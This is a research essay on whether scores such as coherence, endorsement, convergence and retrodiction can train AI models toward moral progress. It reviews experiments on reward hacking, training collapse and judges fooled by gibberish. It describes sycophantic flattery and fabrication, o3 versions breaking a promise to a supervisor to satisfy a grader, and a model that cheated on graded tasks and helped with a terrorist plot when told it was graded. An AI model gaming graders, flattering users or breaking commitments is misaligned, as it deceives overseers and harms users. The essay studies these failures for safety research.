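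Training on a retrodiction score would probably make small leaks more serious. If only a few of a model's answers about racial segregation draw on leaked text, they hardly affect its score on an ordinary test. But those answers would match later opinion unusually well, so they would earn higher rewards. Reinforcement learning would then make such answers more common. The developer would see the score rise and might conclude that the model had become better at moral reasoning.

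Teaching a historical model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern views. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. To improve the model further, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, which they say inevitably made its behaviour more modern. An earlier version came out "speaking in listicles". Training with such a judge can presumably teach a model modern moral attitudes too. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting every answer in the training data to words from an old source passage and a short list of function words. Yakura and colleagues point out more generally that the cutoff has to hold in the finished system people talk to, not only in the underlying model.

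Another difficulty is that a retrodiction test needs a model that reasons well but hasn't been trained on later texts, and so far the models that reason best have been. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, such as how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would have judged a British official's role in Indian education. Talkie was the best of the open models at assigning high probability to the genuine answers. When models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better, but no model was fully convincing.

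For abolition, the shortage of text makes this worse. TypewriterLM's texts come mostly from the nineteenth century, so a model trained only on text up to 1750 would have far less to learn from. Models with cutoffs of 1913 and 1930 can't be tested on abolition, because it had already happened by then. They could be tested on later changes, such as the end of colonial rule and legal segregation, but the published tests of these models mostly cover events, general knowledge and language.

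Old books also give a partial picture of what people believed. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard's library collections. Enslaved people, servants and colonial subjects wrote few of those books, although many of them presumably already believed that their treatment was wrong. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to a historical model does not establish what the people of its time believed. A model might therefore appear to predict a new moral view when it has only recovered one that many people already held but could rarely publish.

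### The difference between a trend and progress

Suppose researchers solved all these problems, built a capable model with no information from after 1913, and asked it which moral views would gain support in the United States over the next twenty years. It could correctly answer that more people would come to believe the state should sterilize those it considered unfit to have children. Indiana had passed the first such law in 1907, other states followed, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's. This forecast would reflect an accurate picture of the period, and the model would earn a higher retrodiction score for making it.

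Removing sterilization from the test while keeping cases such as votes for women would bring back the problem of judging the past by present-day values. ProgressGym illustrates how hard this problem is to avoid. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no assumption about the direction of progress, yet they measure a model's values by how often it picks the answer they labelled "progressively-inclined". The historical models still determine the target, but modern people chose the questions and decided which answer to count.

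A training set could also include so many moral changes that nobody has to pick them by hand. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, by Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, estimates the moral associations of more than 20,000 concepts over 150 years of American English. The program learns from which words appear together in old texts and from modern data on which words people associate. For recent texts, its estimates match people's actual associations fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.67.

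This removes most of the selection, but it makes the difference between change and progress even clearer. Ramezani and colleagues found that countries and groups at war acquired more negative moral associations, and that the losing side's associations were more negative than the winning side's. Losing a war doesn't make a country's cause worse, but a method trained to predict such changes would have to learn that people tend to think badly of the losers, along with whatever it learned about moral insight.

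If moral views moved steadily toward the same place, that might be evidence of progress. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) compares this idea with a random walk. He imagines a culture with 26 values, such as racial equality or sexual purity, each somewhere between −1 and +1. If the values drift at random, there is no progress, even if each generation approves of its own values.

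Such a history would still look like an approach to present-day values. Suppose each of the 26 values takes an independent random step every century, with variance σ², and ignore the limits at −1 and +1. The expected squared distance between today's values and those of t centuries ago is then 26σ²t. Values from eight centuries ago are typically about 2.8 times as far from today's as values from one century ago, because √8 ≈ 2.8. Anyone who looks back will therefore see successive generations move closer to the present view, whatever that view is. On questions of worldview, Qiu and colleagues found that models from more distant centuries generally had less similar values, a pattern that a random walk would also produce.

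Schwitzgebel proposes a better test. If history tends toward moral truth, cultures that start far apart should move toward the same values, and cultures that have reached those values should rarely leave them for long. Researchers could look for this pattern across many societies and centuries, though he admits this would be hard to do well. Finding the pattern would be evidence against a random walk, but it wouldn't show that the values were right, since societies might also settle on values that make them richer or safer.

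A developer who wants to reward progress therefore needs a moral judgment from outside the historical record. In practice, the developer makes a short list of changes that people now approve of, and a model trained on the list learns to predict our approval. If we are wrong about something important, such as how we treat animals, the change that would correct us is missing from the list because it hasn't happened yet. Some of the changes on the list may also be mistakes we haven't recognized.

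## Which score degrades fastest?

Training on any of the four scores can break its link to better moral judgment, though probably at different speeds. No published study appears to have trained the same model on all four and compared the results, so any ranking has to be inferred from separate experiments, most of them in mathematics. The best current guess is that a retrodiction score becomes uninformative soonest, convergence training does the most damage to a model's answers, and the failures of endorsement training stay hidden longest.

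### Three meanings of "fast"

Saying that a score degrades fast can mean that the goal stops improving after very little training (early onset) or that it then falls a long way (depth). A developer also needs to know how long the failure goes unnoticed (visibility), because a slow decline that nobody sees can do more harm than a sudden one that ends the training run.

Training on a score that degrades sooner doesn't always reduce accuracy more. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without an answer key and train on those judgments. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning step by step. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were right, about the same as before. The score degraded from the start, since accuracy never improved,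 but accuracy hardly fell either. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment with majority voting, accuracy rose for hundreds of training steps and then collapsed.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also distinguishes a growing gap between score and goal from a real decline in performance on the goal. In one of its examples, a revised prompt raised the pass rate that an AI judge gave a system's explanations from 23% to 80%. The revision only adopted vocabulary the judge favored, and the system was no more precise at finding defects.

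Zhou also shows how large the gap can get. If a share A of answers is right, and the judge accepts a share f of the wrong answers and rejects a share m of the right ones, the pass rate exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − A)·f − A·m,

which can never be more than 1 − A. When the model was right 20% of the time, the limit was about 80 percentage points and the gap reached 74. When it reasoned step by step and was right 84% of the time, the limit was 16 points and the gap was 9. The score can therefore mislead most on questions that the model usually gets wrong. For moral progress, those are the questions on which current opinion is mistaken.

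### The closest comparisons

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from He and colleagues, who trained one small model on the same 17,000 or so maths problems with five different rewards, all computable from the model's own outputs. One reward was majority voting, and the other four rewarded confidence in different ways.

With all five scores, performance rose and then fell. It fell most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Self-certainty is high when the model strongly favours a few possible next words over the rest. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next word, made the model repeat itself. Even after extensive tuning of the training settings, the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

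The ranking of the rewards differs between models. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting, self-certainty and low entropy on several models and two main training sets, MATH and DAPO-14k. All three rewards led to collapse on both sets. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on GSM8K, a separate test of school maths.

| Model and training problems | Self-certainty | Low entropy | Majority vote | True answers |
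|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 80.7 | 87.2 | 89.8 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | 77.6 | 80.8 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 71.8 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO-14k | 44.8 | 82.8 | 64.1 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 74.9 | 66.2 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k | 74.7 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

Majority voting did best in four rows, and low entropy and self-certainty did best in one each. Self-certainty was always worst for the Qwen models, and low entropy was always worst for Llama. Most of these scores are well above the models' starting scores, so they presumably come from before the collapse and show how much each reward improved the models, not how soon it failed.

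Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting Rahman and colleagues tested, although it was one of the two slowest rewards to fail in He and colleagues' experiments. If the ranking of three rewards on maths problems changes between two families of models, a ranking of four moral scores can only be tentative.

These comparisons also cover little of the moral question. Majority voting is a convergence score, but the confidence rewards are at best loosely related to coherence, and none of the rewards resembles retrodiction. When Wilson and colleagues compared single updates in mathematics, the updates from majority voting and from a learned reward model, a kind of endorsement score, both pointed in almost the same direction as updates from true answers. Any large difference between the two scores must therefore develop over many updates.

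*Co-rewarding* proposes two main repairs. The first rewords each problem and rewards the model when its answer to one version matches the majority answer to the other. Rewarding agreement across wordings adds a coherence score to the convergence score. Training stayed stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO-14k. The second repair takes the majority answers from a slowly changing copy of the model, so a flaw in the model's answers takes longer to affect the labels. Training stayed stable on both sets, and the Qwen3-4B model trained on DAPO-14k reached 91.9% on GSM8K, compared with 75.9% for the rewording method. It was evidently too easy for the model to give matching answers without solving the problem, and it would probably be just as easy for a model trained on moral questions.

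### Why step counts are not comparable

The effect of a training step depends on how many answers the model writes, how strongly each reward changes it and what it could do beforehand. Comparing the 100 steps of the Old Bailey experiment with the 400 to 600 steps that majority voting took to peak on hard maths problems therefore doesn't show that endorsement fails sooner.

He and colleagues trained seven models with majority voting and identical settings, and recorded when fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. This took between 14 and 195 steps, so the choice of model alone can change the timing by a factor of about 14.

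The number of problems matters too. In the same study, training on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a mathematical model in which two processes compete. The model gradually settles on a separate answer to each problem, while any habit that pushes all its answers the same way also grows. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle, so the habit has more time to take over. Collapse begins at roughly

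N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²·G)

problems, where δ is the initial size of the habit, λ is how strongly it affects each answer, and G gets smaller as the model's initial confidence rises.

For yes-or-no questions with votes among three answers, G is about 0.51 if the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, and 0.057 if it gives it 73% of the time. The more confident model can therefore train on about nine times as many problems before it collapses. Above 79%, a small shared habit shrinks instead of growing. If this carries over to moral questions, convergence training would fail soonest on disputed ones, where a model is least confident. Ding's simulations agree with the formula, but in a small neural network the formula poorly predicted which runs would collapse.

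A better basis for comparing scores is how often the untrained model already does the wrong thing and gets rewarded for it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with AI judges that sometimes accept worthless answers to maths problems, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each trick they calculated

exposure = answers per step × frequency of the trick × share the judge accepts.

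With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 4% of answers but passes 20% of the time has an exposure of about 2.0, so the model should exploit the first one sooner. In the 12 main runs where a model learned to exploit a trick, the first trick it exploited always had the highest exposure. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the model exploited the trick. The researchers had made the tricks more common before training because the original model almost never used them, but the worst moral habits are already common enough for training to reinforce without this step.

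### The four scores side by side

The table combines these results with the separate results for each score. The visibility entries are judgments, since nobody has measured visibility in a comparable way.

| Score | Cheapest way to raise it without improving | Condition broken | Type of evidence | Onset where measured | Visibility of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Apply one simple rule or hedge every time | Separate judgments | One experiment on moral argument; labelling of facts and opinions | No peak measured; moral judgment flat or slightly worse after training | Medium: tests of other qualities can reveal it |
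| Endorsement | Flatter evaluators or make up support | Evaluators free from steering | Persuasion games, studies of advice, AI judges in maths | Immediate in Zhou's experiment; more fabrication within 100 steps in the Old Bailey game | Low: training favours what evaluators miss |
| Convergence | Give the popular answer, or one answer to everything | Independent reasoners | Mathematics and science | From 14 to about 1,000 steps | High after a collapse; low for a shared prejudice |
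| Retrodiction | Repeat what is already known about later views | History not used to fit the method | One exploratory benchmark and some survey forecasts | Not measured | Low: the answers match current opinion |

### A small historical record

Retrodiction differs from the other scores because its test material runs out. A developer can write new dilemmas, recruit another panel or sample more answers within days, but a large moral change can take decades.

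Suppose historians could agree on twelve large, separate moral changes. Their directions amount to twelve yes-or-no facts, which a language model can easily memorize. If the developer holds back four of the changes for testing, those four provide only a rough check, which weakens each time the developer uses it to choose between models.

A result from Rahman and colleagues seems to count against this worry. They trained a small mathematics model on just eight problems, rewarding correct answers, and its accuracy on a 500-problem test rose by about 30 percentage points. A few examples can evidently draw out an ability that a model already has. Eight moral changes might likewise draw out good moral reasoning if the model had already absorbed it from its training text.

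But the benefit depended heavily on the model. A Llama model learned the eight problems within 55 steps instead of about 300, and gained only 11 points. The researchers could tell the two cases apart because they had hundreds of other problems with known answers, whereas a developer who trained on eight of the twelve moral changes would have only four left to test on.

Using a short list of moral changes may also limit the damage from training on it. He et al. found that training on 32 problems changed their model much less than training on 512, and they suggest that the model mainly memorized answers to the 32. Their training signal was majority votes, so the result may not carry over, but a model trained on a short list of moral changes might also memorize the list and otherwise change little. The developer could then no longer use the list as a test, but the model would not be much worse.

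### A provisional ranking

The scores most plausibly start to degrade in this order: retrodiction, endorsement, coherence, convergence. With a modern base model, retrodiction fails before training starts, because the model can already repeat what happened. Endorsement comes next because the behaviour that exploits it, such as siding with a user who is in the wrong, was already common in the leading models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The evidence only weakly supports placing endorsement before coherence. Convergence comes last because majority voting usually brings real gains before the score degrades.

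The strongest objection to this ranking is that convergence ranks last because of results from mathematics, where a model's mistakes on different problems are mostly unrelated. On questions where an era shares a prejudice, majority voting would not help even at first, and convergence would rank near the top. The ranking therefore applies to an average over many moral questions and is not a reliable guide for a developer who cares mainly about the era's blind spots.

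Endorsement can also last longer than its rank suggests. He et al. had models check their own answers to number puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. The rewards became less accurate at around step 200 but then recovered, and the models kept improving. The same may happen with moral questions that have a clear factual answer, but it seems less likely for disputes about values, where an evaluator has no simple calculation to check.

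Convergence degrades the most, followed by coherence, endorsement and retrodiction. Training on majority votes can produce a model that gives the same answer to every problem. Coherence methods have fallen to about the level of guessing in some experiments. Endorsement training has increased fabrication and flattery, but factual accuracy stayed flat in Zhou's experiment and fell by only about two points when Hackenburg and colleagues selected the most persuasive replies. A model trained on retrodiction would probably drift towards present-day opinion, so it would fail to improve but would not collapse.

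This ranking may mostly reflect what researchers measured. Accuracy in mathematics can fall to zero, whereas none of the endorsement experiments fully measured the quality of the model's moral advice. A larger drop also doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because a developer would quickly discard a model that answered every dilemma identically but might release one that gave millions of people slightly worse advice.

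Degradation is hardest to see in endorsement, followed by retrodiction, coherence and convergence. Endorsement training selects for whatever the evaluators don't notice, and adding more evaluators may not help. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of three models from different developers accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Zhou's judge caught nearly all the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was shown. On a moral question, though, this method could show only that the model disagreed with the judge's current view.

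The sycophantic GPT-4o update is the obvious counterexample, since OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The fabrications that Wei and colleagues studied also became more blatant with training. But the update affected a huge number of users, and the Old Bailey trials came with lists of evidence. A milder bias, or one that affects only a few users, could last much longer.

Retrodiction ranks second. It could arguably rank first, because a model that has only learned present-day views will look right to nearly everyone until those views change, but a developer can predict this failure without observing it.

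### An experiment that could settle the question

For a direct comparison, researchers would train a separate copy of the same base model on each score. They would mainly need a hidden standard, a set of right answers that never appears in the training text, prompts or rewards. Zhou used the answer key to the maths problems this way.

For moral judgment, researchers could invent a society. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment (2026)* describes a related technique, in which simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries each have six numerical weights for different moral concerns. Researchers could choose one set of weights as the hidden standard and give the society's present members a flawed version. For instance, the standard might give foreigners' welfare a weight of 1 while the society gives it 0.1. The researchers would then write a history in which the society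 had already corrected some similar mistakes.

All four rewards are easy to define in this world. The model would earn the coherence reward by giving verdicts that fit together, and the endorsement reward by making arguments that the flawed citizens approve of. It would earn the convergence reward by matching the majority of several models trained on the society's texts, and the retrodiction reward by predicting later corrections from earlier records. A further copy would train on the hidden standard itself to show how much the model could improve, and another would train on random rewards to show how much it changes without useful feedback.

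Every copy should train on the same set of at least a few thousand questions, because a test with 100 could make convergence look safer than it is. Researchers would save each copy at the same KL divergences from the base model, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and grade it against the hidden standard. Onset is the divergence at which the grade peaks, and depth is how far the grade falls afterwards. To measure visibility, researchers could have reviewers who don't know the standard examine each saved copy and say whether they would stop the training. The delay between the peak and the reviewers' decision to stop shows how long the failure went unnoticed. Each score would need several runs, since the moment of collapse may vary by chance.

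Comparing scores at equal KL divergence is fairer than comparing them after equal numbers of training steps, but it doesn't make the scores equally easy to exploit. Wahi points out that a small change can make a flaw much more frequent if it is already common. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, raising it to 50% and changing nothing else requires a divergence of about 0.8. If it starts at 0.01%, the same rise requires about 3.9. Researchers should therefore also report how common each trick was before training. Otherwise they might attribute a flaw to the score when it came from the particular base model.

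An invented society would show how the scores behave when a known error is widespread, but real moral disagreements are messier. Old scientific mistakes could provide a second hidden standard. In 1930 most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, so a model trained only on earlier text, such as Talkie, has probably learned their error. Researchers could test whether training on coherence, endorsement or convergence moves it towards the right answer or makes it more confident in the wrong one. Retrodiction would be harder to include, because the model has already read about the scientific changes before 1930. Today's moral consensus would be a worse standard because it would count agreement with us as progress.

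## Can combining scores, or holding one back, prevent the failure?

A trick that raises one moral score may lower another. A model that sides with whoever it is talking to should win approval, but it will contradict itself when both people in a quarrel ask it who is right. Training on endorsement and coherence together would discourage this flattery, and adding the other two scores might discourage more tricks. A developer could also train less, or keep one score out of training and use it only to check the result.

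### Averaging the scores

Suppose each of the four scores equals the true moral quality of an answer plus an error. If the errors all have the same variance and any two of them have a correlation of r, the error of the average has a variance of

(1 + 3r)/4

times that of a single score. Unrelated errors (r = 0) mostly cancel, which cuts the variance to 0.25. At r = 0.8 it is still 0.85, and even a hundred scores with the same correlation would only bring it down to 0.80.

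*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that developers can be misled if they look for shared errors by checking whether the scores disagree. The paper studies panels of AI judges, but its algebra applies to any set of scores. The table applies it to four scores, with both quantities given as fractions of one score's error variance. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the scores and their mean.

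| Correlation of errors | Error left in the average | Disagreement between scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The scores differ least when their average is least reliable. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can work out the shared error from the scores alone. If all four scores overrate confident answers by two points, they will be the same as if confident answers really were two points better.

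Comparing the four scores with a stronger judge doesn't show whether they share errors, because the judge's errors look like shared ones. Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. Ideally the measures are of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge, but no exact checker exists for disputed moral questions.

Errors that the scores share matter more when a developer searches through many answers. If the errors are light-tailed and the averaged score's error has variance v, picking the highest-scoring of K answers overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2v·ln K) on average. For 1,000 answers and a single score with an error variance of 1, this limit is 3.7. Averaging four such scores halves the limit to 1.9 if their errors are unrelated, but only lowers it to 3.4 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

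Nobody has measured this correlation for the four moral scores, and it probably depends on the question. For a quarrel between neighbours, the scores' errors may have little in common. On an era's blind spots, however, all four scores favour current opinion. Mainstream views score as the most coherent under a model trained on modern text, evaluators approve of them, other models repeat them, and the usual retrodiction tests use them as the end point of history. Averaging should therefore reduce ordinary mistakes much more than the mistakes that moral progress would correct.

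### Experiments with several reward models

Early experiments were encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, but replaced the single reward model with five small ones trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they made a quarter of the preference labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

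When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented any decline in the goal. Averaging the scores did not prevent a decline when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and performance suffered.

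Coste and colleagues chose at random which labels would be wrong, though, and ensembles handle random mistakes best. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all their members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members had differed since pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage.

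*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model trained to solve school maths problems with rewards from several evaluator models. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still rose at first and then collapsed late in training while the reward kept climbing.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how AI judges may be slightly more doubtful about one kind of correct answer than about others. A model trained on their rewards can then stop giving such answers altogether, even when it has the knowledge to do so. Using several judges doesn't help if they share the doubt. This failure is especially relevant to moral progress, because a model might learn never to make unfamiliar moral claims if its judges are a little more sceptical of them.

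Cautious rules, such as rewarding the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the scores, could make the failure worse. In 1750 an argument against slavery might have scored well for coherence but badly for endorsement and convergence, so both rules would have discouraged it. A mild defence of the slave trade could have scored tolerably on all four measures.

### Stopping early

If performance on the goal rises before it falls, a developer can try to stop training near the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that guarantees training ends before this performance starts to fall. The paper treats the score and the goal as two directions. When the angle between them is 0°, they rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

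A walker wants to reach a distant village, but the only score he can measure is how far north he has gone. The village lies 60° west of north, so each metre north takes him half a metre closer. Then he reaches a fence that runs north-east. If he follows it, his score still rises, but only by 0.71 metres for each metre he walks, and each metre takes him 0.26 metres further from the village.

The slower rise is the signal to stop. Under the rule, the walker stops when each metre he walks takes him less than sin θ metres north. For 60° the threshold is 0.87, so he stops at the fence. If the village were only 30° west of north, the threshold would be 0.5 and he would correctly carry on, because following the fence would then bring him closer to the village.

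Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as finding a route across a grid, where they could calculate the goal exactly. Without the rule, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With it, the goal never fell, but the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The rule loses this reward because it has to allow for every goal within the angle θ. If the village were 60° east of north, following the fence would be an excellent way to reach it, but the walker would still stop.

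The guarantee requires an upper limit on the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than the limit the developer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgment or from how the score was learned. A developer could use these methods to estimate how closely an AI judge matches a human panel, but not how closely the panel matches moral progress. Where an era has moral blind spots, people may approve more of worse views. The angle would then exceed 90°, and even the first step of training would do harm.

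### Sampling from trusted answers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, another way of limiting pressure. It starts from a distribution of answers people already trust, such as those of the model before training. It then picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of those answers (the top tenth if q = 0.1) instead of taking the one with the highest score.

This procedure makes any answer at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm grows by at most that factor. If q = 0.1 and 0.1% of the trusted answers do serious harm, at most 1% of the selected answers will. The developer can calculate this limit without knowing how closely the score follows the goal.

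Kwa and colleagues described a catastrophic case in which training makes a one-in-a-billion answer appear one time in a hundred, with hardly any KL divergence. A quantilizer avoids this case. With q = 0.1, the same answer could appear at most one time in a hundred million.

The same limit applies to rare good answers. Suppose people in 1750 had trusted a model that condemned the slave trade in one of every 10,000 answers about it. With q = 0.1, at most one in 1,000 answers would condemn it after selection. For at least half the answers to condemn it, q could be no larger than 1/5,000, and the limit on harm would then be 5,000 times the original level.

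The developer could instead take several small steps, treating the selected answers as the new trusted distribution each time. Four rounds with q = 0.1 could make condemnation the usual answer, but they could do the same for an equally rare harmful answer. The guarantee would be meaningful only if people had good reason to trust the answers after each round, and most people in 1750 would probably have stopped trusting the answers as soon as those answers began to condemn slavery.

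### Keeping a score out of training

A held-out score is one that the developer keeps out of both training and model selection. For example, *Consistency Is Not Validity* measured sycophancy without training on it and found that making the model more consistent had not made it much less sycophantic.

Holding back a score works as a check only if its errors differ from those of the training score. Suppose the errors of the two scores are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of r, and a developer selects answers whose training score is 10 points too high. The held-out score for those answers will be too high by an average of 10r points. If r is 0.8, it will rise by an average of 8 points without any improvement in moral quality, and the developer may take the rise as independent confirmation.

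A held-out score also becomes a target if the developer releases whichever version of a model does best on it. According to Redwood Research, selection favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets the model selected. Selection would therefore favour a tendency to impress the people who run the final test.

Repeated use makes a test less reliable, even if the developer never sees the questions. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions about morality. A developer submits 100 sets of random answers and learns only the total score of each. A set that scores above 50 is slightly more likely than chance to be right on any given question, and so is a set that scores below 50 once every answer in it is reversed. If the developer makes these reversals and then takes the majority answer to each question, about 79 of the 100 answers will be right,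 even though the developer has learned nothing about morality.

Few developers would do this deliberately, but a developer who keeps every change that improves the held-out score learns about the test in much the same way. A larger test slows this learning. With 10,000 questions, the same 100 attempts would raise accuracy only to about 53%. Developers can also limit the feedback to whether a model passed, or write new questions for each release.

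A developer can easily write new questions to test coherence, and can recruit a new panel to test endorsement. Retrodiction is a poor choice for the held-out score because history offers few large moral changes, and those already appear in most models' training data. Replacing a test removes only the errors that came from overusing it. A new panel from the same society, for example, will still share the old panel's prejudices.

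Good results on a held-out benchmark also don't show that a score is safe to optimize. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark scored optimized gibberish above good answers.

### Does training on many scores teach a model to please graders?

Combining scores and holding one back both rely on a model learning a separate trick for each score. The model might instead learn to work out what any grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

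In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies then behave differently, each doing what it believes its grader rewards.

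They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

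The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it didn't. A developer who tested only the first case would have concluded that training had improved the model's character. Across 14 coding tests involving morally neutral style choices, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers. Their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

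These versions of o3 had no safety training, and most of the tests were about programming, so a released model that gives moral advice may behave differently. But Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common. They also doubt that a wider range of training tasks would remove it, since a model that correctly predicts how it will be graded also gets full marks on the new tasks.

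A wider range of scores might even encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a developer divides 12,000 training steps equally among the scores. A trick that works on only one score gets 3,000 steps of practice if there are four scores, but only 300 if there are 40. Working out what the grader rewards gets all 12,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first. Researchers may soon be able to test such arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common.

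The developer doesn't have to reward such a trait directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If answers become more common in proportion to their reward, the change in a trait's average level is

Cov(trait, reward) / average reward.

Suppose 10% of answers try to please the grader and earn 0.7 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. After one round, the share of grader-pleasing answers rises to 13.5%. In the paper's simulation, traits that went with high reward became more common and those that went with low reward became rarer, although the reward was never based on the traits themselves.

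Good moral judgment would also raise all four scores, so varied training could favour that instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness improved a model on 44 of 53 benchmarks. The model also became harder to corrupt through later training. Merely learning to please graders would not easily explain that resistance, though it might explain the benchmark gains.

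The outcome probably depends on the questions that graders get wrong, because pleasing the graders earns more reward than good judgment on those questions and the same reward on the rest. Adding a fifth or sixth moral score would therefore help if it corrected the other scores' errors, but if it shared those errors, it would further train the model to please graders.

A model may also try to please graders only in situations that look like tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks but behaved normally in ordinary conversations. If told in the prompt that a grader would mark its answer, it would help with things it otherwise refused, such as a terrorist plot.

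If moral training had a similar effect, a held-out exam would mainly measure how the model behaves in exams. A better check would give the model ordinary requests that raise moral questions, such as a plan for a farm or a letter to a tenant, and look at whose interests it considers.

Developers could also apply Højmark and colleagues' method to moral views. One copy of the trained model would learn that graders reward concern for insects while users find it silly, and another copy would learn the reverse. If each copy's verdicts about insects matched what it had learned its graders reward, the model's high moral scores would be poor evidence of moral judgment. Developers should run this test sparingly, because using its results to choose which models to release would make the test another optimization target.
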